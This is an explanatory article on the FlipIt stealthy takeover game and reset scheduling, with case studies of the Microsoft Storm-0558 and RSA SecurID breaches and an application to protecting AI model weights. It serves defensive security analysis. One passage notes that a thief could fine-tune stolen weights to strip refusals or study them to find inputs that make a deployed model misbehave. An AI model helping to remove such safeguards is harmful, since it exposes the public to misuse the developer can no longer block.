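# Stealthy takeover games, periodic resetting and the theft of AI model weights

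## Background: hidden compromise, resets and model weights

A stealthy takeover game is a mathematical model in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a secret key, without seeing each other's moves. The best known of these games, FlipIt, appeared in a conference talk in 2011 and in a journal article that went online in 2012. Its inventors wanted to work out how often a defender should spend resources returning a system to a safe state when the defender can't tell whether anyone has broken in. Companies that hold the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work, now face the same question, but it is harder for them because a thief who has copied the weights keeps the copy however well the company cleans up its systems afterwards.

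### Acting without knowing

Someone who steals data usually leaves the original in place, so the owner doesn't find it missing, as they would a stolen car. A cryptographic key, for example, is a secret string of bits that a computer uses to encrypt messages or to sign them to prove who sent them. If an intruder copies the key, it keeps working for its owner.

Cryptographers have mostly assumed, when building their systems, that this does not happen. In *Illegitimi non carborundum*, a talk at the CRYPTO conference, Rivest (2011) compared the habit to relying on the Maginot Line, because people make good keys, distribute them carefully, and then assume that their defenses will hold. Earlier research had allowed for the theft of part of a key, for instance by splitting the key into shares on different machines, but rarely for the loss of everything at once. Rivest also pointed out that a defender's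 uncertainty grows with time. Someone who changed a key yesterday can be fairly confident that nobody else has it, but much less confident a year later, even if they have seen no sign of a theft.

How soon a key theft is discovered depends partly on what the key is used for. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) note in *FlipIt* that a thief with a decryption key can read intercepted messages without leaving any readily visible sign. To use a stolen signing key, however, a thief has to show other people forged messages, and one of them may notice a problem.

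That is roughly how Microsoft learned of an intrusion in 2023. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group that investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key from 2016 and was using it to forge the tokens that give users access to their email accounts. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. State Department staff detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because they had written a custom alert for an access log available only with a premium license. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

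Industry analysts link the same group to the 2011 breach of the security company RSA, a breach that is part of FlipIt's history. RSA, then a division of the storage firm EMC, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about every minute. The token computes each code from a secret key that the login server also holds, so the scheme is secure only if the keys stay secret. In March of that year RSA told customers in an open letter that attackers had extracted information related to SecurID. It said it was confident that nobody could use the information for a successful direct attack on a customer, but acknowledged that it might weaken the product as part of a broader attack. RSA did not specify what the attackers had taken, but the Cyber Safety Review Board later described it as the secret keys that generate the codes. In June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen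 information in an attempted attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the attempt.

RSA's staff discovered the attack while it was in progress, but *Written Testimony* (Coviello, 2011), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cites a Verizon study in which 86 percent of victims learned of the breach from someone else, after it had happened. Art Coviello was RSA's executive chairman and had products to sell, but his conclusion that organizations should assume compromise is probable, if not inevitable, has since become ordinary advice.

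Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Alina Oprea, three of the four researchers who wrote FlipIt, worked at RSA Laboratories, the company's research arm. The fourth was Ronald Rivest of MIT, whose surname is the R in RSA. Rivest presented the game in August 2011, five months after the disclosure. The paper lists RSA among the victims of advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded intruders, directed by human operators, who stay in a network for a long time and move slowly to avoid notice. Drawing on such attacks, the four started from the assumption that every so often the attacker learns everything, including secret keys, and the defender does not find out straight away.

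### Resets and their price

A defender who cannot rely on detecting a compromise can still reset the system on a schedule. A reset returns the system to a safe state whether or not anyone has compromised it. It removes any intruder, but if there was none, the defender has spent the money for nothing, and the defender may never learn whether there was one.

The most familiar reset is changing a password. It shuts out anyone who had learned the old one, but it takes each user a little time and gives them something new to remember. People who must keep changing a password also tend to make small, guessable alterations to the last one. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), NIST, the US standards agency, forbids services to demand periodic password changes and requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise. This rule does little against a thief who leaves no evidence.

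NIST takes the opposite position on cryptographic keys. Rotating a key means issuing a new one and no longer accepting the old one for new work. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a public draft, suggests a limited working life for most types of key, partly to limit the damage from a single theft and partly to limit the time intruders have to reach the key. It suggests one to three years for a private signing key. The reasoning is based more on the risk of theft than on mathematics, since someone is more likely to gain unauthorized access to a key within two years than within one. NIST admits that the costs of changing keys can be "painfully high", for example when an organization has to decrypt and re-encrypt a very large database. Changing keys by hand more often can also raise the risk of exposing one, because people make mistakes.

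Microsoft's stolen key was a casualty of exactly this trade-off. The company rotated its consumer signing keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating them altogether, and it had no automatic alert for keys that had grown too old. The 2016 key, due for retirement that March, was still valid seven years after Microsoft created it. Had the company retired it on time, the forged tokens of 2023 would have failed, and nobody would have needed to know about the theft. (The group might have used a newer key instead. The Board could not rule out that it had taken others.)

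A defender can also rebuild a server by wiping it and reinstalling its software from a clean copy, which removes programs that an intruder has hidden there. Rebuilding takes administrators' time, and nobody can use the server until it is finished. Van Dijk and colleagues expected virtual machines to reduce both the labor and the downtime. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and many can share one physical machine. An administrator can delete one and start another from a clean image in far less time than it takes to rebuild real hardware. Even then, a data center has to stagger the replacements so that too many servers are not offline at once.

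RSA's reset was much clumsier, because the secrets were stored in physical devices that other people carried. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) reported that the offer covered virtually all of the 40 million tokens in use. But in the letter that Finextra printed, RSA offered new tokens only to customers with concentrated user bases, and a different kind of login check to those serving large numbers of consumers. In its quarterly filing for investors, *Form 10-Q* (2011), RSA's parent company EMC recorded a charge of $66.3 million for expanding its help to customers, which is too much to spend on a reset every month.

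### What model weights are and where they sit

A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random values and adjusts them step by step, using huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. RAND, an American research institute, defined weights in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The software that runs a model is short by comparison, and much of it is public knowledge, so most of what the developer paid for is in the weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which is a lot to smuggle out over a network but fits on a pocket-sized drive.

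Developers hold the weights in several places. During training, thousands of chips each keep part of the weights in memory, and the software regularly saves snapshots to storage so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Developers also store and back up the finished version. To serve customers, they load more copies onto inference servers, which run the model and produce its answers. These servers are often spread across several data centers and sometimes sit in a cloud company's facilities.

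Each location is vulnerable to theft in a different way. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and restricting access by role. This encryption protects weights only when they are not in use. An inference server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder with deep enough control of the machine may be able to read them from memory. The server is also hard to isolate because it has to send answers to people outside the company, even if only through intermediaries.

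A thief with a full copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model privately. Paying customers send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them, block some of them and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. The thief can also train the model a little further, at a small fraction of the original cost, to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. RAND lists targeted attacks among the dangers, because someone who can study the weights at length may find inputs that make the developer's deployed model misbehave.

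A thief who copies a model's weights does not get the training data, the staff who know how to build the next model, or the chips to serve millions of users. Still, RAND calls the weights the crown jewels of an AI developer's work. The Cyber Safety Review Board used the same image for a cloud company's signing keys, but the owner of a stolen signing key can revoke it, a remedy that the owner of stolen weights lacks.

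### Control and possession

Suppose a burglar copies the key to an office, goes in at night and photographs a document. The next day the owner changes the lock. The burglar cannot get in again, but still has the photographs. The owner has regained control of the room, but nothing done to the room or its lock will make the document secret again.

In the Microsoft case, canceling the stolen key shut the intruders out but could not recover the emails they had taken. Almost immediately after the key was canceled, they began sending phishing messages to try to get back into the same mailboxes, a good sign that they had lost access. By then they had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

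A key is also information, so a thief still has the old key after a rotation, but other people's machines no longer accept it. That is usually enough protection for a password or a signing key, and RSA's replacement tokens made the secrets stolen in 2011 useless in the same way. Rotating a key that encrypts data protects only the data encrypted afterwards. NIST warns that a thief could use such a key on past as well as future material, so any message the thief recorded before the rotation stays readable.

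The theft of weights is even worse, because a thief can use them whether or not anyone else's machines accept them. The stolen file will work exactly as before even if the developer changes every password, rotates every key and rebuilds every server.

Van Dijk and colleagues offered their model for an attacker who wants persistent control of a target, as opposed to one on "a one-time mission". Copying a set of weights looks a lot like a one-time mission, but breaking in and copying the weights are separate events. As Coviello told the committee, a hostile presence on a network does not mean that the valuable information will inevitably be stolen. An attacker who is inside but has not finished copying has little besides control, which a reset can take away.

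### Some terms from game theory

An attacker who expects a reset every week will behave differently from one who expects it every year. This makes resets harder to schedule than if break-ins were like disk failures, which occur at about the same rate whatever the owner plans. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each player's result depends on the others' choices. A player's strategy is a complete rule for when to move, and the payoff is a number that measures how well the player did.

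A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does.

If a company rebuilds a server every month, an attacker's best response might be to break in every ten days. If the company would then do better by rebuilding weekly, the two schedules are not in equilibrium, because the company has a reason to change its schedule, and the attacker may then have a reason to change too. An equilibrium is a guess about where these adjustments could stop, and it is a reasonable guess only if both sides roughly know each other's costs and act sensibly on that knowledge. A defender with a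 dominant strategy doesn't need to make this guess, because the strategy is right against any attacker in the model. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore look for dominant strategies first, often within a limited class of schedules, and describe the strategies that remain when they cannot find one.

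## The FlipIt game of 2012 and its answer to how often to reset

FlipIt models the contest over a server or a key as a game with two players, one resource and one kind of move each. In van Dijk and colleagues' illustration, the attacker and the defender each have an imaginary control panel with one button and one light, and neither can see the other's panel. Pressing the button gives a player control of the resource, and the light flashes if the other player had control until then. If the light stays dark, the player already had control and wasted the press. Rivest called a press that takes control a flip and a wasted one a flop, and pointed out that players who don't know who is in control cannot avoid flops. According to *Crypto '11 (belated)* (2011), a blog post about the conference where Rivest presented the game, people often talked about it over the following week.

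### The rules

The defender has control at the start, and the game never ends. Either player can press at any moment, and each press costs the defender k0 or the attacker k1. If both press at the same instant, the presses cancel out. The defender's press stands for a reset and the attacker's for a takeover, and both always work. Neither player can hold just part of the resource.

A move may be as small as changing one password, but van Dijk and colleagues also describe a macro-level game, in which the resource is everything a company wants to protect. In that game, a takeover is a whole hacking campaign, and a reset means patching every machine, changing every password and reinstalling every critical server.

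Both players measure their costs in time. If an hour's control of a mail server is worth $50 to the company and rebuilding the server costs $400, then the company's cost per reset, k0, is 8 hours. The attacker's k1 is the cost of a break-in divided by what an hour's control is worth to the attacker, so it falls if break-ins become cheaper or the attacker values access more.

A player's benefit is the fraction of time they are in control minus what they spend on moves per unit of time:

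benefit of player i = γi − ki αi

Here γi is the player's control share and αi is the number of moves per unit of time. If a defender controls the resource 80 percent of the time and resets it every ten days, and each reset counts as the loss of one day of control, the benefit is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The score is the average over an endless game, so no single year affects it. Van Dijk and colleagues considered discounting, which gives early gains more weight than late ones, but left it out because the plain average is simpler. A player who never moves has a benefit of at least zero, so no sensible player accepts a negative one.

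In the standard version the players ignore even the light. They learn nothing useful from their own moves, so each could write out a full list of move times before the game starts. (An attacker who can tell when the last reset happened is harder to deal with.)

### Two players on fixed schedules

The game is simplest to solve when both players use periodic strategies. The defender resets every δ0 = 1/α0 units of time, and the attacker moves every δ1 = 1/α1. Each player picks the time of their first move at random, because otherwise an opponent who knew the schedule could move just after each of that player's moves and hold the resource almost all the time.

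Take first a defender who moves at least as often as the attacker, and look at the gaps between resets. The attacker's gaps are at least as long as the defender's, so no more than one takeover falls between two resets. The chance that one does is δ0/δ1, which equals α1/α0. It is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, so on average the attacker holds the resource for half of it. With weekly resets and a takeover every four weeks, for example, a quarter of the weeks contain a takeover, and the attacker controls the resource for an eighth of the time. In general the attacker's control share is α1/(2α0), and subtracting the cost of moves gives:

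defender's benefit = 1 − α1/(2α0) − k0α0

attacker's benefit = α1/(2α0) − k1α1

If the attacker moves at least as often as the defender, the same argument applies to the gaps between takeovers, and the shares swap over:

defender's benefit = α0/(2α1) − k0α0

attacker's benefit = 1 − α0/(2α1) − k1α1

These are averages over the random starting times, and a single game can turn out much worse. If both players have the same period and the attacker's first move comes just after a reset, all its later moves will too. In his talk, Rivest avoided this problem by assuming that real schedules drift a little. In the paper, van Dijk and colleagues have the player choose a new random starting time at the 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th moves, and so on. In the long run, each game's result then approaches the average.

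How often should the defender reset against an attacker whose rate doesn't change? Each increase in the reset rate wins back less control than the one before, while the cost goes up steadily. The defender should stop speeding up when the two balance, which happens when α1/(2α0²) = k0, or

α0 = √(α1/(2k0))

Because of the square root, a defender facing four times as many takeovers should reset only twice as often. But if the attacker moves more often than 1/(2k0), each reset gives the defender less than k0 of control before the next takeover, so the best response is to stop resetting and leave the attacker in control. A real company would instead look for a cheaper kind of reset or take the servers offline, but the game doesn't include those options. The attacker's best response has the same form, with the two players' rates and costs swapped.

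### Where the schedules settle

Van Dijk and colleagues found the Nash equilibria of the periodic game by calculating where the two players' best-response curves cross (their Theorem 1). The equilibria depend on which player gives up less to make each move.

| | Reset rate α0 | Takeover rate α1 | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0 < k1 | 1/(2k1) | k0/(2k1²) | 1 − k0/k1 | 0 |
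| k0 = k1 | 1/(2k0) | 1/(2k0) | 0 | 0 |
| k0 > k1 | k1/(2k0²) | 1/(2k0) | 0 | 1 − k1/k0 |

The player with the more expensive moves always ends up with a benefit of zero. That player still controls the resource some of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth.

The paper and the talk both use the example k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5. If the unit is a week, a reset costs as much as a week of control is worth, and a takeover costs as much as a week and a half. The first row of the table gives a reset rate of 1/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3, or one reset every three weeks. The takeover rate is 1/(2 × 1.5²) = 2/9, or one every four and a half weeks. The ratio of the takeover rate to the reset rate is 2/3, and the attacker's control share is half of that, 1/3, which leaves the defender 2/3. The defender spends 1 × 1/3 on resets, for a benefit of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The attacker spends 1.5 × 2/9 = 1/3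 on takeovers, which equals the value of its control, so its benefit is 0.

With a reset every three weeks, a takeover brings the attacker a week and a half of control on average and costs a week and a half, so the attacker would do just as well by attacking less often or not at all. The rate of 2/9 is in the equilibrium only because it makes a three-week period best for the defender: √((2/9)/2) = 1/3. That rate is therefore a weak prediction of what a real attacker would do.

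Keeping the attacker's cost at 1.5 weeks and changing the defender's gives the following equilibria.

| Cost of a reset (weeks) | Weeks between resets | Weeks between takeovers | Defender's control share | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

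As long as resets are cheaper than takeovers, lowering their cost further makes the attacker attack less often and leaves the defender's reset rate unchanged. If the attacker kept to the old takeover rate, the defender would want to reset more often, and attacking would then lose money. The attacker therefore has to slow down until the defender is again content to reset every three weeks. In the last row, where a reset costs twice as much as a takeover, the defender resets only four or five times a year and is in control a quarter of the time.

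Researchers still build on the periodic game. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the contest, uses it as the basic model because it suits regular defensive checks and persistent attacks.

### Why equal intervals are best

The rules don't require either player to keep a regular schedule, so Van Dijk and colleagues studied the much larger class of renewal strategies, in which a player draws each waiting time independently from the same probability distribution. In an exponential strategy, for example, the player has the same small chance of moving at every instant, however long ago the last move was. According to their Theorem 4, a periodic strategy with a random start does better than every other renewal strategy with the same average rate, whichever renewal or periodic strategy the opponent uses. Moves at the same rate cost the same, so the advantage comes entirely from being in control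 for a larger share of the time.

In the talk, Rivest hinted at the reason by remarking that the average time between buses is not the average wait for a bus. If a bus comes exactly every 10 minutes, passengers who turn up at random wait an average of 5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 1 minute and 19, there are just as many buses, but 19 out of 20 passengers turn up during a long gap, and the average wait rises to about 9 minutes. If the gaps are exponentially distributed with the same average gap, the average wait is 10 minutes. An attacker who breaks in at a random moment is like one of these passengers, with the reset as the bus, but wants the wait to be as long as possible.

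The proof turns this into an exact argument. The player who moved last has control, so the defender wants the time since the last reset to be short. Let f(y) be the probability density of that time, and let G(y) be the probability that the attacker has moved within the last y units of time. Then

defender's control share = ∫ f(y) [1 − G(y)] dy

The term in brackets can only fall as y grows, so the defender should put as much of f as possible at small values of y. In a renewal strategy with rate α0, f(y) equals α0 times the chance that a waiting time is longer than y, so it never exceeds α0. The best possible f therefore equals α0 from 0 to 1/α0 and zero afterwards, and only equal intervals of length 1/α0 produce this f.

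A second version of the example, which Rivest solved for two players with exponential strategies, shows the size of the effect. With the same costs, the equilibrium rates are 6/25 for the defender and 4/25 for the attacker, and the defender is in control 60 percent of the time. If the defender switched to equal intervals without moving more often, that share would rise to about 73 percent.

Both players do better in the exponential game than in the periodic one. At equilibrium, the defender's benefit is 9/25 instead of 1/3, and the attacker's is 4/25 instead of zero. (Rivest's slide lists 6/25 for the attacker, but the rate and control share on the same slide give 4/25.) Each player gains by switching to periodic moves, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off once they have both switched and adjusted their rates.

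Theorem 4 covers only renewal strategies. Rivest conjectured that a periodic strategy is also the best response to a renewal strategy among all strategies that ignore feedback, but he and his three coauthors did not prove it. The theorem gives the pattern to use at a given rate, but not what the rate should be. It no longer holds if the attacker can find out when the last reset took place, because regular resets are easy to predict.

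### Driving the attacker out

A defender can also reset so often that attacking is no longer worthwhile. An attacker who moves once, at a random point between two resets, controls the resource for half of the interval on average. If the interval is shorter than 2k1, that gain is less than the takeover's cost, k1. A second takeover in the same interval doesn't help, since it costs as much as the first and adds less control. An attacker who gets no feedback should leave the resource alone. The drop-out threshold is therefore a reset rate of 1/(2k1).

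In the example the threshold is one reset every three weeks, which is also the equilibrium rate. A defender who resets slightly more often than that has control all the time and spends a third of the value of that control on resets, leaving a benefit of almost 2/3. This is twice the equilibrium benefit for practically the same number of resets. But the result is not an equilibrium, because once the attacker has gone, the defender could save money by resetting less, and then the attacker would have a reason to come back. To deter the attacker, the defender has to stick to a schedule that looks wasteful, and the attacker has to know about it or guess it.

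The defender also has to know k1, which is harder. Suppose the defender believes that a takeover costs a week and a half and resets a little more often than every three weeks, but the attacker has found a less costly way in, or values access twice as much as the defender thought, so the true cost is three quarters of a week. The attacker's best response is to attack about every two weeks. The defender expected to be in control all the time but is in control only about 35 percent of the time, and the defender's benefit is close to zero. Since takeovers are hidden, the defender may not find out.

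### Passwords, keys, virtual machines and audits

Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make a reset cost far less than a takeover, so that they can reset often enough to make the attacker give up. Lowering the cost of a reset is the safer part of this advice, because a lower k0 increases the defender's benefit at any pair of move rates. It therefore helps even if the attacker is irrational or the defender has misjudged k1.

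Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) put dollar figures on the idea in *Defending against the Unknown Enemy*. The team was the four inventors and three colleagues from RSA. They first examined the then-common company policy of changing email passwords every 90 days. They put the cost of a change at $17, the price of a help-desk call in a Gartner case study of a beverage company, and assumed that control of an account was worth $2 a day to either side. That makes k0 8.5 days. Stolen email passwords sold for $4 to $30 on underground markets, so k1 was between 2 and 15 days.

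On these figures, the 90-day policy is worse than doing nothing. Attackers can see when a stolen password stops working, so they soon learn the schedule and can steal the new password straight after each change. The company pays for the changes and gets almost no control in return. Bowers and colleagues recommended changing passwords at random intervals instead, but this is hard to turn into a policy because, in their table, a $2 difference in the black-market price of a password changes the whole schedule. If a stolen password costs $18, the best average interval is 66 days. At $20 it is 10 days, because at that price the company can drive the attacker out. Changing a password every 10 days costs $1.70 a day to protect an account worth $2 a day. The team said the numbers were only for illustration.

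The figures are more useful as a sign that passwords are poorly suited to scheduled resets. Whenever a stolen password costs less than $17, the reset is the more expensive move, and the defender's equilibrium benefit is zero even against an attacker who can't see the schedule. NIST now forbids services to require periodic password changes. It didn't base that rule on FlipIt, but the game's arithmetic supports it.

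Resetting works much better for keys that computers use among themselves. Bowers and colleagues imagined a company with 10,000 keys, each guarding one employee's documents. Replacing a key costs $1. For each key a thief holds, the company loses $200 a year, but the thief makes only $4. An attack costs $10,000 and captures all the keys at once, so the thief needs three months of control to break even. If the thief gets no feedback, the company can make the attack unprofitable by replacing every key at least every six months, which costs $2 per key per year. If the thief can see when the keys change, the company has to replace them every three months, which costs $4.

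The $4 is the least certain number here. A foreign intelligence service might value the documents far more than a criminal who has to sell them. But replacing the keys would be worthwhile even if $4 were far too low. If the thief valued each key at $40 a year, the company would have to replace the keys every 18 days, at $20 per key per year, which is still a tenth of the loss it prevents. The replacements would cost as much as the loss only if the thief valued each key at about $400 a year. The password case has no such margin for error, mainly because making a person choose a new password costs $17, while replacing a key costs $1.

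Bowers and colleagues also considered a cloud company that stores the keys and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any one of them. A thief who takes all 10,000 then has a 63 percent chance of being discovered. The team assumed that discovery makes the stolen keys worthless, so the attack becomes less attractive and the keys can last longer. Against a thief who can see the changes, the interval between key changes rises from three months to 248 days, and the yearly cost per key falls from $4 to $1.47.

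Website certificates are a current example of resets that have become easy enough to do often. A certificate is a file in which a trusted company vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a website, and browsers stop accepting the file after its expiry date. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages between March 2026 and March 2029. The Forum, a voluntary association of browser makers and certificate issuers, allowed certificates to last 60 months under its first rules. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted for the ballot, as did 25 of the 30 issuers that took part, and the other five abstained.

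The CA/Browser Forum did not use FlipIt, but part of its reasoning is similar. Canceling a bad certificate works only if someone notices the problem and acts, and then only if browsers get the message, which they often don't. Expiry happens whether or not anyone has noticed anything. Hardly anyone would want to renew certificates by hand every few weeks, and the Forum expects the change to encourage the use of software that does it automatically. (A renewal helps against a stolen key only if the site creates a new key at the same time.)

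Servers can be reset quickly if they run as virtual machines, which Bowers and colleagues estimated an administrator could restore in a couple of minutes. They also suggested raising k1, the other side of the ratio. A company can split a key among several servers so that any incomplete set of pieces reveals nothing. An attacker then has to control all the servers to get the key, which multiplies k1 by the number of servers.

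Information is also worth paying for, because defenders who monitor their systems can time their resets better. They can make the attacker's timing worse by hiding when resets happen. The team suggested, for example, not logging when a system was cleaned, although a gap in the logs could hinder the company's own investigators.

The last application reverses the usual roles by treating a cloud company as the attacker and its customer as the defender. The customer pays the company to keep files on fast, reliable storage, but can't easily tell whether it has quietly moved them to something cheaper. Downgrading the storage is a takeover, and an audit that forces the company to restore the promised service is a reset. The company sees every audit, so audits at regular intervals would be nearly useless. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommended unpredictable audits, ideally ones that the company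 can't distinguish from ordinary file requests.

### Persistent control

The audit fits the game well because the customer cares about the fraction of time that the files are where they should be. The key example also fits, because employees keep adding and changing documents, so a thief who loses access loses something of value. In both cases the attacker wants persistent control rather than a one-time mission, which is the condition van Dijk and colleagues set for the macro-level game.

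The condition follows from the game's scoring, which uses each player's long-run average. Suppose an attacker gets in once, takes something worth 1,000 weeks of control, and never comes back. After t weeks the theft has added 1,000/t to the attacker's average, and this amount approaches zero as t grows. The defender's loss disappears from the average in the same way, so a theft of any finite value, however large, has no effect on either player's long-run score.

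The drop-out threshold has the same limitation. It compares the cost of a takeover with the value of half a reset interval of control, which makes sense only if the attacker's gain grows with time in control. An attacker who needs only an afternoon to copy a file will take over the system if the file is worth more than the takeover costs and the next reset is unlikely to come before the copy is finished.

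Van Dijk and colleagues cite the breach of RSA as one of the attacks that motivated their study of the game, but even that breach only partly satisfies the condition. They note that its ultimate goal was reportedly to steal military secrets or intellectual property from organizations that used RSA's tokens. Replacing the tokens does not undo such a theft.

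## Attackers who can see the resets, and players who must learn

The standard FlipIt game gives neither player any feedback, although some real attackers, such as password thieves, can tell when a reset has happened. Van Dijk and colleagues also analyzed a version that is harder for the defender. A last-move attacker learns, on making a move, exactly when the defender last reset the resource, while the defender still learns nothing. (An attacker who saw the whole history of resets would do no better against a periodic or renewal strategy, since each waiting time is independent of the earlier ones.)

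### Regular resets become predictable

Suppose a company rebuilds a server every three weeks. Attackers who know the interval and the date of one rebuild can work out the dates of all the later ones. They can break in just after each rebuild and control the server almost all the time. With a reset period of δ, the company's control share falls to zero and its benefit is −k0/δ, so it would do better never to rebuild the server.

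The company can still make the attacker give up by resetting often enough. A last-move attacker spends k1 on each takeover and gets control for a whole reset interval, so it gains from attacking only if the interval is longer than k1. If the company resets at a rate above 1/k1, the attacker quits. Just above that rate, the company has control all the time and a benefit of about 1 − k0/k1.

To make the attacker drop out, the defender must therefore reset twice as often as in the standard game, where a takeover brings only half an interval of control on average. In the example where a reset costs a week of control and a takeover costs a week and a half, the defender must reset every week and a half instead of every three weeks, and the benefit of driving the attacker out falls from almost 2/3 to 1/3. This is also why the company imagined by Bowers and colleagues had to replace its keys every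 three months instead of every six once the thief could see the changes. If a reset costs more than a takeover, the defender's benefit, 1 − k0/k1, is negative, so driving out a last-move attacker costs more than the resource is worth.

### Random resets hide the next date

When the intervals between resets are exponentially distributed, an attacker who learns the date of the last reset can't use it to predict the next. The attacker is in the same position after every move, so it should wait the same length of time, δ′, before each new one. According to van Dijk and colleagues' Theorem 6, the best last-move strategy is therefore either to move periodically or not to play.

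Let λ be the average number of resets per unit of time. After each move the attacker has control until the next reset, or until the next move if no reset comes first. This lasts (1 − exp(−λδ′))/λ on average, so the benefits are:

attacker's benefit = (1 − exp(−λδ′))/(λδ′) − k1/δ′

defender's benefit = 1 − (1 − exp(−λδ′))/(λδ′) − λk0

Setting the derivative of the attacker's benefit to zero gives the attacker's best period (Theorem 7):

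exp(−λδ′)(1 + λδ′) = 1 − λk1

The left side is always positive, so the equation has a solution only if λ is less than 1/k1. At rates faster than 1/k1, the average wait for the next reset is shorter than k1, so a takeover can't earn back its cost.

In the same example with resets every three weeks on average, λk1 is 0.5, and the equation gives a takeover about every five weeks. The defender is in control 52 percent of the time and gets a benefit of 0.18. Resets at regular three-week intervals would leave the defender with no control and a benefit of −1/3.

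The defender still has to choose λ. Theorem 8 gives the best choice against an attacker who will work out the rate and respond to it, and the answer depends on the ratio of the two costs. If k0 is less than 0.854 times k1, the defender does best by resetting at a rate of 1/k1 and driving the attacker out, for a benefit of 1 − k0/k1. Otherwise the defender should tolerate some attacks and set

λ = (1 − (1 + z)exp(−z))/k1

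where z = λδ′ is the smaller solution of k0/k1 = (exp(z) − 1 − z)/z³. If each move costs either player a week of control, for example, the defender should reset every 7.7 weeks on average. The attacker then moves every 4.8 weeks, and the benefits are 0.13 for the defender and 0.54 for the attacker.

When the cost of a reset falls slightly and takes the ratio below 0.854, the best reset rate jumps more than fivefold and the attacker's benefit drops from about 0.46 to zero. A defender whose cost ratio is near 0.854 can't be confident of either policy, because a small error in estimating k1 could change which one is better.

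When the defender drives the attacker out, exponential and regular resets give the same benefit, 1 − k0/k1. The random schedule is better when the defender has misjudged the attacker. Suppose the defender resets every week and a half, expecting that to be enough, but a takeover costs only three quarters of a week. A last-move attacker is then in control all the time if the resets are regular, but the defender keeps control 52 percent of the time if they are exponential with the same average interval.

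### Adding a minimum wait

An exponential schedule sometimes produces two resets in quick succession, and the second is usually wasted. Van Dijk and colleagues tried to avoid this with a delayed-exponential strategy, in which the defender waits for a fixed time Δ after each reset before starting the random wait for the next one. By their Theorem 9, an attacker who finds that the last reset was less than Δ ago should wait until the fixed wait ends, then a further constant time before moving. If the fixed wait is already over, the attacker should wait only the constant time.

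They had no formula for the resulting benefits, so they simulated the game, averaging the results of 10 runs of 100,000 time units each. For most cost ratios, they set the cost of a reset at 5 units. They then searched a grid of fixed waits and reset rates for the combination best for the defender.

| k1/k0 | Average units between resets, exponential | Average units between resets, delayed | Defender's benefit, exponential | Defender's benefit, delayed |
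|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 26 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 6 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 14 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

When a takeover costs twice as much as a reset, the fixed wait raises the defender's benefit from 0.50 to 0.72. The attacker drops out under either strategy, so the gain comes entirely from resetting less often. At these costs, the defender could get at most 0.75 by driving out an attacker who sees nothing, so the delayed schedule recovers nearly all of what the defender loses to the feedback. The fixed wait helps much less at equal costs, where the attacker keeps playing. Nobody has proved that the delayed-exponential strategy is the best renewal strategy against a last-move attacker, and van Dijk and colleagues left the question open.

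These results assume that the last-move attacker must carry out a full takeover to learn when the last reset was. That is false for many passwords, because a thief can check by logging in, which takes almost no effort. Van Dijk and colleagues call this a probe move. A thief who checks every few minutes and can buy the new password at once will retake the account after every change, however irregular the schedule. This is worthwhile for the thief whenever the average interval between changes is longer than k1. In the table's fourth row k1 is 10 units, so an average interval of 18 would no longer deter this attacker.

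When the attacker automatically sees every reset, the defender has no reset dates to hide, so regular intervals can be a good choice again. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyzes such a game, in which attacks take time, and proves that periodic defense is a best response to an attacker who doesn't adapt.

### Announcing the schedule

Frequent resets deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them. Van Dijk and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers a defender who announces the reset rate before the game starts, and so chooses it knowing that the attacker will respond. Both players move periodically. The attacker doesn't know the dates of the resets and gets no feedback during play.

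If k1 is at least (4 − √12)k0, or about 0.54k0, the defender should announce a reset rate just above 1/(2k1). The attacker then stays away, and the defender's benefit is almost 1 − k0/(2k1). When the two costs are equal, the announcement raises that benefit from zero to almost 1/2. Announcing the rate works even if a reset costs somewhat more than a takeover.

Announcing a fast reset rate helps because the defender commits to it first. The attacker then has to take the rate as fixed, and the only sensible response is to leave. This works only if the attacker believes that the defender won't quietly skip resets.

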